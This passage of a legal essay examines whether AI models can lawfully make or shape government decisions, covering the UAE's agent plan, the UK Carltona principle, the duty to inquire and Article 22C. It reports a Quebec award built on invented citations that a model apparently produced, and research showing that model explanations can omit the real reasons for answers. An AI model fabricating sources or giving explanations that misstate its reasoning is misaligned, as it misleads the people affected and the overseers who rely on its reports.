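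The UAE may also be unusually able to carry out such a plan. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that the computing capacity was largely in place and that redesigning workflows, policies and processes would be the hardest part. A government that can change procedures in every ministry at once has an advantage there, although a badly designed procedure would spread just as fast. Five days after the April announcement, Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council and put it in charge of supervising AI projects across the federal government, according to Dubai Media Office. The first list of services followed less than three weeks later.

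### Scale, the causal trail and the burden of proof

In a commentary published the month of the announcement, Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh called the plan "reckless". Ramos oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and Stojmenova Duh is a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation. Their argument draws largely on older automated schemes, such as Australia's Robodebt and the system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

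Their first objection is to the scale of possible errors. A caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while an agent's can hurt thousands before anyone notices. When software applies fixed rules, its mistakes are uniform, which makes them easier to find and correct together. This is less true of agents that interpret documents, because they may misread one company's filing and correctly read another that looks almost the same. A search for one known fault would then miss many of the victims.

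Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also argue that when agents decide in sequence, each step building on the last, the cause of a harm is effectively untraceable by the time the harm appears. This seems too strong. If every agent logged the records it used, an investigator could trace the welder's cancelled insurance back to the misread filing. Sheikh Mohammed's promise that AI will improve "in real time" poses a harder problem. If the system that refused the welder in March has changed by June, nobody can rerun the decision unless the government has kept the old version. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh add that suppliers' trade secrets may hide how a system works.

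Their objection about the burden of proof is the most serious for permits. They argue that automated systems make citizens prove their innocence when the state should have to justify its actions. One of their examples is a migrant worker who loses his residency because a system cannot parse his employer's filings. The welder would have limited time to prove that he has a job, although his employer and the ministry hold the documents. A fairly simple rule would help by keeping the old permit valid until an officer has looked at the case. The government's announcements contain no such rule.

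The two authors rely on the most ambitious version of the plan, in which AI acts without human intervention. Sheikh Mohammed used that phrase for what models can do today and did not say that every service would work that way. The authors' argument about incentives is better supported. The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the new system, so a minister who adds a human check to every refusal may get a worse assessment even if adding the check is right.

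### Answering upwards

The UAE's parliament, the Federal National Council, can debate bills and question ministers but cannot dismiss them. The president and his fellow rulers hold that power, and Sheikh Mohammed made the 2025 reshuffle with the president's approval. Most residents are foreign nationals, who would probably have no vote even if the country had full parliamentary elections.

So ministers answer mainly to those above them, and this can be quite effective. A ruler who is angry about a failing service can replace the minister without waiting for an election or a parliamentary majority. Each minister heads the ministry's AI team, so it is also clear whom to blame if the project fails.

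But rulers can act only on what they learn, and their figures may not show the welder's problem, because refusing him would count as a fast, completed transaction. The government reported 92% satisfaction with priority services in 2025, a figure that would hardly change if agents wrongly refused one applicant in 200. To find such cases, the government would need to publish refusal and reversal rates or have an independent body examine a sample of files. Sultan AlRaeesi, an Emirati expert on AI policy, has called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability for the cabinet's adviser, according to WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026). The AI agents that handle permits need such rules at least as much.

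Courts are another possible check, and they matter more where parliament is weak. UAE law gives powers to ministries and ministers, so a refused applicant could ask a court whether any law lets software use those powers, much as the Albanian judges asked. It is hard to say how a UAE court would rule, or whether an applicant such as a welder could afford to bring the case. The cabinet has ordered the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care that will cover legal liability and patients' rights, but it has announced nothing comparable for residence permits.

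People can also leave. Sheikh Mohammed has called the trust the UAE has built over decades "the currency we rely on", and a government that depends on foreign workers and investors has good reason to avoid a reputation for arbitrary refusals. But being able to leave protects the welder much less than it protects an investor who can move a company to Singapore.

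## The United Kingdom: can a model act in a minister's name?

In Britain, a letter that begins "The Secretary of State has decided" usually reports a decision made by an official whom the Secretary of State (the title of most senior ministers) has never met. The Carltona principle makes this lawful. If the principle also covered AI, a department could let a model refuse visas in the minister's name without new powers from Parliament. The principle probably doesn't cover AI, though the question is less clear-cut than it first looks. For most welfare benefits, Parliament authorised decisions by computer in 1998.

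### Why an official's decision is the minister's own

The Carltona principle is named after a wartime dispute over a factory. Defence regulations let the Commissioners of Works, headed by the minister, requisition property, and an assistant secretary in the Ministry of Works and Planning requisitioned Carltona Ltd's factory on their behalf. The company argued that one of the commissioners should have considered the matter personally, but the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943.

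Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, reasoned that ministers have so many functions that "public business could not be carried on" if they had to attend to them all personally, words Lord Kerr quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams* (2020). He also had a constitutional reason, which was that the minister answers to Parliament for whatever officials do under the minister's authority. A minister who left an important matter to someone too junior would have to defend that choice in Parliament.

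When an official in the minister's own department approves a £6,200 hardship payment in the imaginary flood scheme, the law treats the minister as having approved it, and the family would sue the minister over it. This is not delegation, because the official holds no separate power, so the rule against sub-delegation does not apply. If the minister instead handed hardship payments to a regional board, the board would hold the power itself and sign its own letters. The minister would normally need a statute to set this up.

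### Powers a minister must use in person

Parliament can exclude the principle, as it did for three powers in the Immigration Act 1971 with wording that barred anyone acting under the minister's authority from using them. In *Oladehinde*, a case about deportation notices, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated those exclusions as evidence that officials could use the Act's other powers.

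Statutes that don't specify who may decide cause more trouble. In *Golden Chemicals* (1976), a judge held that an official could decide to ask a court to wind up a company, however much damage this might do. He thought that politics, not the law, requires ministers to handle grave cases themselves. Later judges let junior ministers fix how long life prisoners must serve before release, partly because there were 274 such cases in 1990 alone.

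The Supreme Court took a stricter view in the case of Gerry Adams, the former leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain him without trial on suspicion of involvement in terrorism. Adams tried to escape twice and received a prison sentence each time. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 opinion in which a government lawyer had concluded that a court would probably require the Northern Ireland secretary to consider each such order personally. There was no evidence that William Whitelaw, the secretary at the time, had personally considered the order against Adams.

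In 2020 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held the order invalid and quashed both convictions, mainly because of the wording of the 1972 legislation. One paragraph let the Secretary of State make an order "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone is a suspect. The next let a junior minister sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr saw no reason for the legislation to separate making an order from signing it unless the Secretary of State had to make it personally. He added that the power was momentous, since it could keep an unconvicted person in custody indefinitely, and that the workload was manageable. Merlyn Rees, who became Northern Ireland secretary in March 1974, had considered every order himself.

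Lord Kerr also provisionally doubted that judges should presume that the Carltona principle applies. He preferred to look at the legislation's structure and wording, and at the gravity of the consequences. Landmark Chambers, a group of barristers, commented that officials may have assumed they could use any power that a statute did not clearly reserve to the minister, and might need to reconsider.

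The government believes Adams's case was wrongly decided. It tried to legislate on the detention orders in 2023, but the High Court found that attempt incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Ministers then put forward two replacement clauses to correct what they call an "erroneous interpretation", and in May 2026 the government told Parliament that these would put it "beyond doubt" that the Carltona principle applied to the orders (Parallel Parliament, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2026). The clauses concern those orders, so they would not obviously undo Lord Kerr's approach to other powers.

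The order failed because the right person had not made the decision. A junior minister was entitled to sign it, so the government's written statement on *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) was wrong to attribute the ruling to the lack of Whitelaw's personal signature. The difference between signing and deciding matters for a department that plans to have a person sign whatever a model produces.

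A model cannot exercise a power that is personal to the minister, because even an official cannot. But such powers tend to be grave and rarely used. Departments mostly want models for decisions they make in the hundreds of thousands, where officials' authority to act for the minister under the Carltona principle is most secure.

### A model in the official's place

The first argument against extending the principle to models is that it was meant for officials. Lord Greene wrote of "responsible officials", and Lord Griffiths, in *Oladehinde*, of a member of the department for whom the minister accepts responsibility. A model is not a servant of the Crown. A minister can instruct an official, discipline one who disobeys, and ask what happened when something goes wrong.

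These differences are not equally important. A minister can instruct a model by having someone change its settings or the policy it works from, and the model may follow the new policy more consistently than 3,000 caseworkers would. But unlike an official, it has no duty to object if the instruction is unlawful. Nor can anyone discipline it, as was the case with Diella. The Carltona principle, however, rests on the minister's answerability, and a minister can be answerable for something that nobody can punish.

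The serious problem is getting a reliable account of why a model made a decision. If a committee of MPs asks why the department refused 900 families, an official can describe what she read and what worried her, and the committee can check her account against the file. A model can also produce an explanation, but that explanation is another output and may not match how the model reached its decision. Sales points out that some systems are too complex for even their designers to understand. A minister who cannot find out why a model made a decision can still apologise for it, but can hardly explain it to Parliament.

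There is also a respectable argument that a model could act in a minister's name. Lord Greene was adapting the law to the size of modern government, and a judge could adapt it again. A minister who used a poor model for important work would have to defend the choice in Parliament, much like one who relied on too junior an official. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), a lecture given in Singapore, Sales describes how English public law grew up around individual human administrators and then adapted to large bureaucracies. He finds in this "a source of some hope" that the law can also adapt to automation, although he thinks the hurdles are higher this time.

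The argument from necessity is weaker than it was in 1943, however. Government would have stopped without the Carltona principle, but it could carry on without extending the principle to models, only more slowly, and Parliament could authorise models wherever the delay became intolerable. The wording of many statutes is a further difficulty, because they let a minister act if something "appears" to be so, or if the minister is "satisfied" of it. When an official decides, a person has formed that view, which may not be true when a model decides. Sales said in November 2025 that the courts would still have to settle whether an automated output even counts as a "decision" under a given statute.

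### The model as the official's tool

A department might avoid this problem by arguing that the official who runs the model makes the decision, and that the model is a tool, like a calculator. The Carltona principle would then cover the official as usual.

For fixed rules this seems right. An official who has checked the code for the £500 flood payment and runs it every night on the day's applications has applied the rule to every applicant. She does not need to look at each address, because doing so would not change the result.

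The tool argument works much less well for the hardship payment. If the model reads a family's file and settles on £6,200, the official who started the program has at most chosen how the department will judge families in general, without judging that family's hardship. Her choice is closer to making a policy, and the law requires someone to stay open to the unusual case. The tool argument therefore gets weaker as decisions require more judgment, unless the official considers the case herself. If she does, a court has little reason to care that a model helped.

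### Parliament's permission: the Social Security Act 1998

Parliament can also authorise computer decisions directly. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, an official may make the minister's decisions on benefits, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". If the law lets an outside contractor make a decision, a computer that the contractor is responsible for may make it too. Parliament has kept adding to the list of benefits, which now includes the state pension and universal credit, the main payment for people on low incomes.

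Section 2 covers "any decision, determination or assessment", with no exception for discretion or judgment. It also extends to the personal independence payment, for which someone has to assess how far a disability limits a person in tasks such as cooking and washing. Read literally, the section would let a model make that assessment. Judges generally treat a statute as "always speaking", meaning its words can apply to later inventions, so the section could cover language models because they run on computers, even though Parliament can hardly have had them in mind in 1998.

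It is unclear whether a court would accept such a broad reading. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, notes that the section assumes a human is responsible for the computer's operation and long predates the widespread use of AI. It warns that a lack of human oversight may still amount to unlawful delegation or fettering of discretion. The delegation argument seems hard to sustain where Parliament has named the computer in the statute. Fettering is a better ground, because permission to use a computer does not extend to ignoring someone's circumstances.

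The responsible officer's role is also limited. The officer answers for how the machine operates, much as in Miller's account of Australia, and the section does not require anyone to look at a claim.

A court can find a rule irrational even when the law clearly authorises a computer to make decisions under it. Universal credit falls when a claimant earns more in a monthly assessment period. To keep the calculation simple enough to automate, the regulations counted pay in the period when it arrived. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, two months' wages could count in one period, and the claimant's benefit for that period dropped sharply. In the *Johnson* case of 2020, which Sales discusses, the government defended this as necessary for automated awards to millions of people. The Court of Appeal held the rule irrational, although the computer had applied it exactly as the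 department wanted.

The 1998 Act also weakens the case for extending the Carltona principle elsewhere. If ministers could already act through computers, Parliament had no need to say so for benefits. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in *Oladehinde*, when it treated express words in some sections as evidence about the others. The inference is not conclusive, because Parliament sometimes legislates only to remove doubt, but a minister with no equivalent of section 2 would take a considerable risk by letting a model decide alone. Australia's disability insurance law of 2026 deals with computers and discretion more directly.

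### The rule against sub-delegation and a Quebec arbitrator

Where neither the Carltona principle nor a statute covers the model, a department faces the rule against sub-delegation, *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"). According to an article on the legal commentary website Mondaq, Canadian courts treat the rule as a presumption that applies to decisions calling for discretion or independent judgment, not to purely administrative acts. A statute can displace the presumption expressly or by implication, but the person or body that receives the power still needs standards to guide its use.

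In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court applied the rule to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. A care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body for a period when it had kept places available without being paid. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the care home gave notice almost three years after the health body's final refusal. An arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, dismissed the claim as too late.

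The arbitrator's reasons relied on a legal article that nobody could find, and on three court decisions and an arbitration award that did not exist. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The award cited no other authorities, except when summarising the parties' arguments. Justice Martin Sheehan concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. He set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. This seems to be the first time a state court has annulled an award because AI drafted it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

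Sheehan set the award aside because of how the arbitrator had reached it, but dismissing the claim may well have been correct. Sheehan rejected the claimants' other argument, that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

The invented sources may not show that the arbitrator delegated his decision. He might have reached his own view after the half-day hearing and used a model only to find support for it, which would be terrible research but not obviously delegation. Sheehan's answer is in his discussion of reasons, where he quoted a Quebec appeal court's remark that judges often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. Someone who leaves the justification to a model and does not check it loses that chance to change his mind. This argument is good, and it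 applies to anyone who has to weigh evidence.

The Quebec Superior Court did not forbid decision-makers to use AI. Sheehan accepted research assistants, clerks and help with translation, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting. He also distinguished two federal cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays visa applicants' information to Canadian immigration officers. Those challenges failed because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. This supports the tool argument in its strongest cases.

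The ruling does not bind British ministers, and even in Canada it concerns an arbitrator, whose role is based on contract. Several of Sheehan's reasons depend on that role. The parties had chosen one particular person to decide, and the law required him to keep his deliberations secret. Ministers, by contrast, routinely discuss cases with officials and have them draft letters, so a rule that the decision-maker must write the reasons would make the Carltona principle unworkable.

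The point about abdication does carry over, and it resembles the British objection to a minister who acts as a "rubber stamp". Invented sources in a decision letter would be strong evidence that nobody had checked the model's work. Sheehan left open whether a court on judicial review might uphold such a decision if the result was reasonable. British ministers should not count on that, because in *Adams* it was enough that the wrong person had acted on the suspicion, whether or not the suspicion was reasonable.

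### Article 22C: rights after an automated decision

Data protection law separately governs what the department owes to the person affected. The UK GDPR is Britain's version of the EU's data protection regulation. Its old Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation. Since 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D have instead allowed organisations to automate such decisions using most personal data, if they have a lawful basis for using the data and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Tighter limits remain for sensitive categories such as medical records.

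Article 22C covers a decision that uses personal data, has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and involves no meaningful human involvement. A refusal of flood relief would qualify. The department would have to do four things:

1. tell the family about the automated decision
2. let the family make representations about it
3. enable the family to get a person at the department to intervene
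4. enable the family to contest the decision.

The safeguards can all operate after the decision. The department could refuse the family's claim on Monday and offer a human review on Tuesday, which gives the family much less protection than an official who can override the model before the refusal takes effect. If the family asked for more money because a disabled daughter needs special equipment, the claim would probably contain health data. The stricter rules would then apply, and the department would generally need either the family's explicit consent or both a law that authorises the decision and a substantial public interest.

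Article 22C does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, because it is aimed at decisions that no person has properly considered. If an official reads the file and could choose another figure, the family has already had a human decision, but it has no right under Article 22C to learn that a model recommended £6,200. A department could therefore be tempted to add a reviewer mainly to avoid the safeguards. Legally, this should fail if the reviewer just clicks "approve", because token involvement is not meaningful. But the family would find this hard to prove, since only the department knows how long the reviewer spent on the file.

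European judges have read the older rule broadly. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. British courts may take this ruling into account but need not follow it. In August 2025 Sales noted that no UK court had yet considered the new articles. He added that data protection law produces few binding precedents, because complaints go first to a regulator, and that it gives no remedy to companies or charities. A building firm that lost a permit because of a model's decision could not rely on Article 22C for its own data.

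Article 22C also does not give a minister power to decide anything. A department could provide all four safeguards it requires and still lose in court because no statute let a model make the decision.

### What Sales wants judges to change

Unlike the EU, Britain has no general statute on AI, so Sales expects judicial review to fill many of the gaps. He thinks Parliament is better placed to say where automation is appropriate but lacks the time. His proposals in the 2025 lectures are mostly about procedure and evidence. These matter because a family cannot argue that a model acted without authority if it does not know that a model was involved.

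Public bodies in judicial review have a duty of candour, which requires them to give the court a full and honest account of the relevant facts, including those that hurt their case. When this duty begins is disputed. Sales would apply it before a claim starts in challenges to automated systems, because a claimant must first persuade a judge that the case is arguable. He also suggests that courts be more willing to extend the usual time limit, which requires a claim to be brought promptly and in any event within three months. A claimant may struggle to discover how an undisclosed system works, find an expert and pay for a report in that time.

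If a system appears to be going wrong across many cases, Sales would have courts require the department to explain how it operates and what results it produces. The department has the information, and courts already draw conclusions against litigants who withhold relevant evidence. He would also use pilot cases or group claims, so that 5,000 families with the same complaint need not bring separate challenges. Judges would have to hear more expert evidence and sometimes let lawyers cross-examine the experts, which is rare in judicial review and expensive. He also suggests that the existing duty to inquire before deciding could extend to checking a system for bias.

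Sales stops short of asking judges to audit government systems. In a 2021 case, the Supreme Court refused to strike down policies merely because they carried some "unacceptable" risk of unfairness, partly because courts are badly equipped to judge such risks statistically. A claimant who challenges a whole policy must show that it will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. This could be very hard to show for a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors nobody can predict, even if the department is candid. An individual family might do better to argue that no one with legal authority had decided its claim.

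## A minister signs a model's recommendation: the British duty to inquire

A department can avoid much of the trouble over legal authority by having the model recommend and a person sign. This is probably the most common arrangement. For example, according to Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, the Home Office used a tool that gave visa applications a risk rating, and the rating strongly affected their outcomes. The person who signs has the legal power to decide, and if their involvement is meaningful, the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply. But a court can still ask whether the person knew enough to decide. It would apply the duty to inquire, a rule that comes from a dispute about grammar schools.

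### Tameside and the right question

English grammar schools choose pupils by academic ability, while comprehensive schools take everyone. In November 1975 the education secretary, Fred Mulley, approved a plan by the Labour council of Tameside, near Manchester, to abolish its five grammar schools. The Conservatives promised to keep them and won the local election in May 1976. By then about 3,000 children had school places for September. The new council said it would honour these and would need to select pupils for only about 240 places at two of the grammar schools, using school reports, records and interviews.

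The Education Act 1944 let the education secretary give a council directions if he was "satisfied" that it was acting or proposing to act unreasonably. On 11 June, Mulley directed Tameside to carry out the old plan. He thought such a late change would cause considerable difficulties and doubted that an improvised selection would be educationally sound. Three teachers' unions had threatened not to cooperate with the selection.

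In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC* (1976), all five judges in the House of Lords ruled against the minister, Mulley. The Act left the choice of schools to the council, so Mulley could not overrule it just because he preferred comprehensives. He first had to conclude that it was acting as no sensible council would. Lord Diplock said that a court reviewing such a conclusion should ask whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it.

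The right question was whether, given the unions' threat, the council was unreasonable to be still pursuing its plan on 11 June. Lord Diplock found no sign that Mulley had considered this. In particular, Mulley had not considered whether head teachers would keep refusing to help once they knew he would not stop the plan, or weighed the risk of a flawed selection against the mandate voters had just given the council. His other grounds, such as teaching appointments and building contracts, had already failed in the lower courts.

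Strictly, Lord Diplock decided the case on the first question. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, puts more weight on the second, because Mulley had not found out whether the selection could work without the teachers. The two failures tend to go together, since someone who asks the wrong question is unlikely to collect the facts needed to answer the right one.

Using a model can easily lead a minister to answer the wrong question. Suppose the flood department trains a model on past hardship claims, and it predicts very accurately which ones officials would have refused. The minister has to decide whether the family making a claim would suffer serious hardship, but the model predicts only whether officials would have refused the claim.

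### How much inquiry is enough

The day after the Lords announced the result, the MP Christopher Price suggested in the Commons that the judges were usurping Parliament's power (Hansard, 1976). Later courts have left ministers a good deal of discretion. Huq cites *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, in which the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what inquiries to make and how far to take them. The court intervenes only if no reasonable body could have thought it had the information it needed, so a claimant cannot win just by showing that more inquiry would have been sensible. Under this form of the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case about a cinema, the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it.

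In *Balajigari* (2019), a case about migrants whom the Home Office suspected of dishonesty over their earnings, the Court of Appeal added that the wider a minister's discretion, the more important it is for the minister to have the relevant information. In the flood scheme, a minister who sees only "recommended: £6,200" learns nothing about the family's savings, insurance or disabled daughter. Relying on a recommendation alone is therefore legally riskiest for the decisions that call for the most judgment.

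### What a minister must know personally

The Carltona principle makes an official's decision the minister's own. In *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005), the government argued that an official's knowledge should count as the minister's too. The case concerned the government's ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety, in medicines and food. Professor Ernst, a leading expert, opposed the ban and had published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. The claimants said ministers had approved the ban without knowing this, according to CaseMine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor*.

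The first judge accepted the government's argument, but the Court of Appeal rejected it. Lord Justice Sedley thought it would let a person decide without the relevant knowledge, which would be held by someone who had no part in the decision. The ban still survived, because the minister who signed the medicines order had known that Ernst disagreed and had seen a summary of his objections, and did not need to read the research.

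Sedley drew on *Peko-Wallsend*, a 1986 Australian High Court case, for the test of whether a summary is adequate. A minister may rely on a summary that leaves out trivial facts. But if it omits a significant fact that the minister is legally bound to consider, and the minister relies on nothing else, the decision is unlawful. One of the Australian judges said the minister needs "the salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter".

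Two rulings on a road tunnel near Stonehenge show how much a minister must be told before deciding. In 2020 the transport secretary approved the tunnel against the advice of five inspectors, and in 2021 the High Court quashed his approval in *R (Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited) v Secretary of State*. He had to consider how the road would affect each protected heritage site. The court accepted that he could have relied on a sufficient summary, but he did not get one. Local Government Lawyer's *The Stonehenge Tunnel case* explains that the missing information concerned effects on which the inspectors had agreed with the road company. People who summarise a dispute naturally concentrate on the points of disagreement, and a model might well do the same. The minister had also failed to compare the scheme with a longer tunnel and a covered cutting.

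The department approved the tunnel again in 2023, and the objectors sued again. They argued that the minister had to decide personally which material was important, which would have meant reviewing more than 1,500 new representations and documents. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited* (2024). It held that officials may filter the material, and that an omission makes the decision unlawful only if the law requires the minister to consider the missing point or if the point is "obviously material", meaning so plainly relevant that ignoring it would be irrational. A brief assertion that a longer tunnel would benefit the stone curlew, a rare bird, was not obviously material.

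A statute can demand more than this. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, in which an Australian minister relied on a summary of people's representations about a sacred site, although the Act required him to consider the representations themselves. Justice Kiefel held that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view of them". A department that plans to use a model for summaries should therefore first check the wording of the relevant Act.

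### When a model writes the summary

None of these cases involved AI, but the *Peko-Wallsend* test would apply easily because it depends on what reached the minister, not on who wrote it. The rule about officials' knowledge would apply too. If a fact that an official knows does not count as known to the minister, a fact on page 61 of a document the model processed can hardly count either.

The courts' reasons for trusting summaries apply less easily to summaries written by models. In the second Stonehenge case, the Court of Appeal relied on experienced officials evaluating the material first. An official who leaves something out has judged that it doesn't matter, and a colleague can ask her why. If a model writes the summary and no official reads the original, nobody in the department has made that judgment. Sedley also expected briefings to separate evidence from advice. In a model's summary,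 "the flood risk is manageable" might be an engineer's finding, an inspector's conclusion or the model's own inference.

A department can deal with much of this by requiring a page reference for every statement and having an official check for omissions. Officials also leave things out, and a model that reads an entire planning file may miss less than a tired official who skims it. A department should lose fewer cases if its summaries improve, whether officials or models write the summaries.

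Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, is more sceptical. He rejects the comparison between a model and a junior clerk, because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world that the clerk has experienced, while a model predicts words. This is a better argument against letting a model supply the reasons for a decision than against using it for a summary that someone checks. He discusses a Nevada plan in which a Google AI service drafts rulings on unemployment benefits and a human referee reviews and signs them. The aim is to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee probably could not check a hearing transcript and the documents in five minutes, even if the draft were excellent.

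### Craig and Huq on the standard

Paul Craig, a leading British public lawyer, argues in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law* that the duty to inquire should be more demanding if AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig questions whether the *Wednesbury* standard is enough. As an alternative, he suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

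Huq would keep the existing standard. He argues that what a minister needs to know depends on the circumstances, and that a minister who relies heavily on a model needs to know whether it is reliable and suitable for the task. If he is right, a court can already hold that it was irrational to decide without that information. The minister therefore has to inquire into the system as well as the individual case, and should inquire further the more they rely on the output. *AI in local decision making*, guidance from the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly applies *Tameside* to the origin and quality of the data behind a decision.

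The two views would often lead to the same result. If a department had never tested its model, it would probably lose under either. But suppose it had tried the model on 50 old files, found that it dropped an important point from two of them, and gone ahead. Under the existing standard, a judge would ask whether any reasonable department could have been content with that test, and might well say yes. On Craig's approach, the judge could ask whether 50 files were enough, and whether two failures were acceptable when people's homes were at stake.

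Huq seems right that the standard can stretch to cover the system. But the standard lets the department decide how hard to look for faults in a product it has usually already bought. The challenger then has to prove that the inquiry was irrational, using test results that only the department holds. Craig's approach would help, but it would also draw judges into the kind of statistical assessment they have been reluctant to make.

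Sales would have courts check whether the official considered how accurate the system is in live use, which fits Huq's approach. But he also suggests that if a public body cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision was unlawful and require a human official to take it again. That would go well beyond *Plantagenet Alliance*.

### A planning appeal with a missing objection

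Suppose a developer wants to build 120 homes on a hillside. The council refuses permission, the developer appeals, and the minister takes over the decision. A planning inspector holds an inquiry and writes a 90-page report. The inspector narrowly recommends approval, but takes seriously a drainage engineer's evidence that run-off could flood 14 houses below the site. A model condenses the report into two pages on traffic, views and school places, omitting the flood risk, and recommends approval. The minister reads the two pages and signs the approval.

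A minister who decides a planning appeal acts quasi-judicially. Unlike a judge, the minister may apply government policy, but because the appeal is also a dispute between parties, the minister must follow a fair procedure and decide on the evidence with an open mind. Sales notes that the law usually implies a duty to give reasons for such decisions. Fairness also restricts what the model may use. If it relied on a news story about the developer that nobody mentioned at the inquiry, the developer would have had no chance to answer it.

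Before signing, the minister should have asked:

1. What were the main objections, and what did the inspector make of each?
2. Which official has read the whole report and compared the summary with it?
3. Which statements are evidence, which are the inspector's opinion, and which come from the model?
4. Has the department tested the model on inspectors' reports, and how often did it leave out something important?
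5. Did the model use anything that the parties had not seen?

The first question would probably have been enough, provided an official answered it from the report and not from the summary.

If a villager challenges the approval, the judge will want to see the two pages. In the kava-kava case, the judges said they would have required the briefing itself if the parties had not relied on the department's description of it, because a court often reads a document differently from an honest witness. The case note *National Association of Health Stores and Another* quotes the passage. The same reasoning would support asking for the model's instructions and test results.

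The judge would then decide whether the flooding was obviously material. It almost certainly was, because an expert gave evidence about it, the inspector took it seriously, and it threatens people's homes, whereas the stone curlew claim was a bare assertion.

The department's best defence would be that the minister had the full report as well as the summary. The Court of Appeal held in 2024 that if officials give a minister documents as relevant, or the minister claims to have considered them, the challenger has to prove that the minister did not consider them. A department could therefore protect a weak summary by attaching 90 pages that nobody opens. The villager could point to a decision letter that never mentions flooding, or to a file that came back signed after ten minutes, but would first have to obtain the department's records. This is a weakness in the law, and models make it worse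 because a polished summary leaves ministers less likely to open the attachment.

The model's own explanation of its recommendation, which the department might also offer, would be poor evidence of how the model reached it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023) nudged models towards wrong answers by making the first option correct in every worked example. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

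If the villager wins, the court will normally quash the approval and the minister must decide the appeal again. Judges sometimes let a flawed decision stand, as in the kava-kava case, where they accepted that the consultation had wrongly left out compulsory warning labels but did not strike down the ban. Here, the inspector's narrow recommendation would make it hard to argue that the flooding could not have changed the result. Even so, the minister could read about the flooding, require better drainage and approve the homes a second time. At Stonehenge, the second approval came two years after the court quashed the first. The courts upheld it, although a new government then dropped the road.

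The villager can find the omission without knowing that a model was involved, because a planning inspector's report is public and can be compared with the decision letter. Many people lack this advantage. Someone whose benefit claim failed because of a bad summary would have no such document to compare, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warned that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them.

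### Searching the statute book for duties to consult

In April 2026, after the British government had announced that it would cut back consultation requirements, Nick Thomas-Symonds, the minister for the Cabinet Office, told MPs that large language models were searching the statute book for every legal duty to consult. The models were also recording which department each duty falls on and when it applies (*Government Departments*, 2026). Asked about human oversight, he replied in *Public Consultation* (2026) that "Decisions remain the purview of ministers."

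That reply explains who decides, but not what anyone checks before the decision. It is also unclear whether the models only find the duties or also help judge which are excessive, because the MP asked about "disproportionate" requirements and the answers mention only finding them.

Finding duties is a sensible job for a model, because an official can check each duty it lists against the Act. If the government uses the list only to choose duties to abolish, a duty that the model misses stays in force. A missed duty would matter more if departments later used the list to work out when they must consult, because the omission could then lead to an unlawful decision.

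A wrong description could do immediate harm. If the list described a duty to consult disabled tenants as a routine reporting rule, a minister might propose to abolish it without knowing what it protected. Courts do not normally review a minister's decision to put a bill before Parliament, so the duty to inquire would be little help, and MPs would have to spot the mistake.

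## Australia's 2026 disability insurance law: a statute that lets computers exercise discretion

A British minister needs Parliament's permission to let a computer decide alone, and ministers have had that permission for most benefits since 1998. Australia's federal parliament has given similar permission dozens of times. In August 2026 it went further, with a law that expressly lets computers exercise discretion in the national disability scheme. A program may do so only by applying rules that a person has written in advance, which makes the law more cautious than it sounds. Its provisions for cases the program gets wrong are much weaker.

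### The minister who is "taken to have" decided

Since 2001, section 495A of the Migration Act has let the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions that the minister could make under migration law. The programs must be under the minister's control, and the minister is "taken to have" made their decisions, which lawyers call deeming. If a program refuses a student's visa, the minister has legally refused it.

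Deeming gives the program's output legal force and gives the student somebody to sue. Australia's constitution guarantees that people can challenge an "officer of the Commonwealth" in the High Court, and a program is not an officer. Deeming resembles the Carltona principle, except that under Carltona an official has considered the case.

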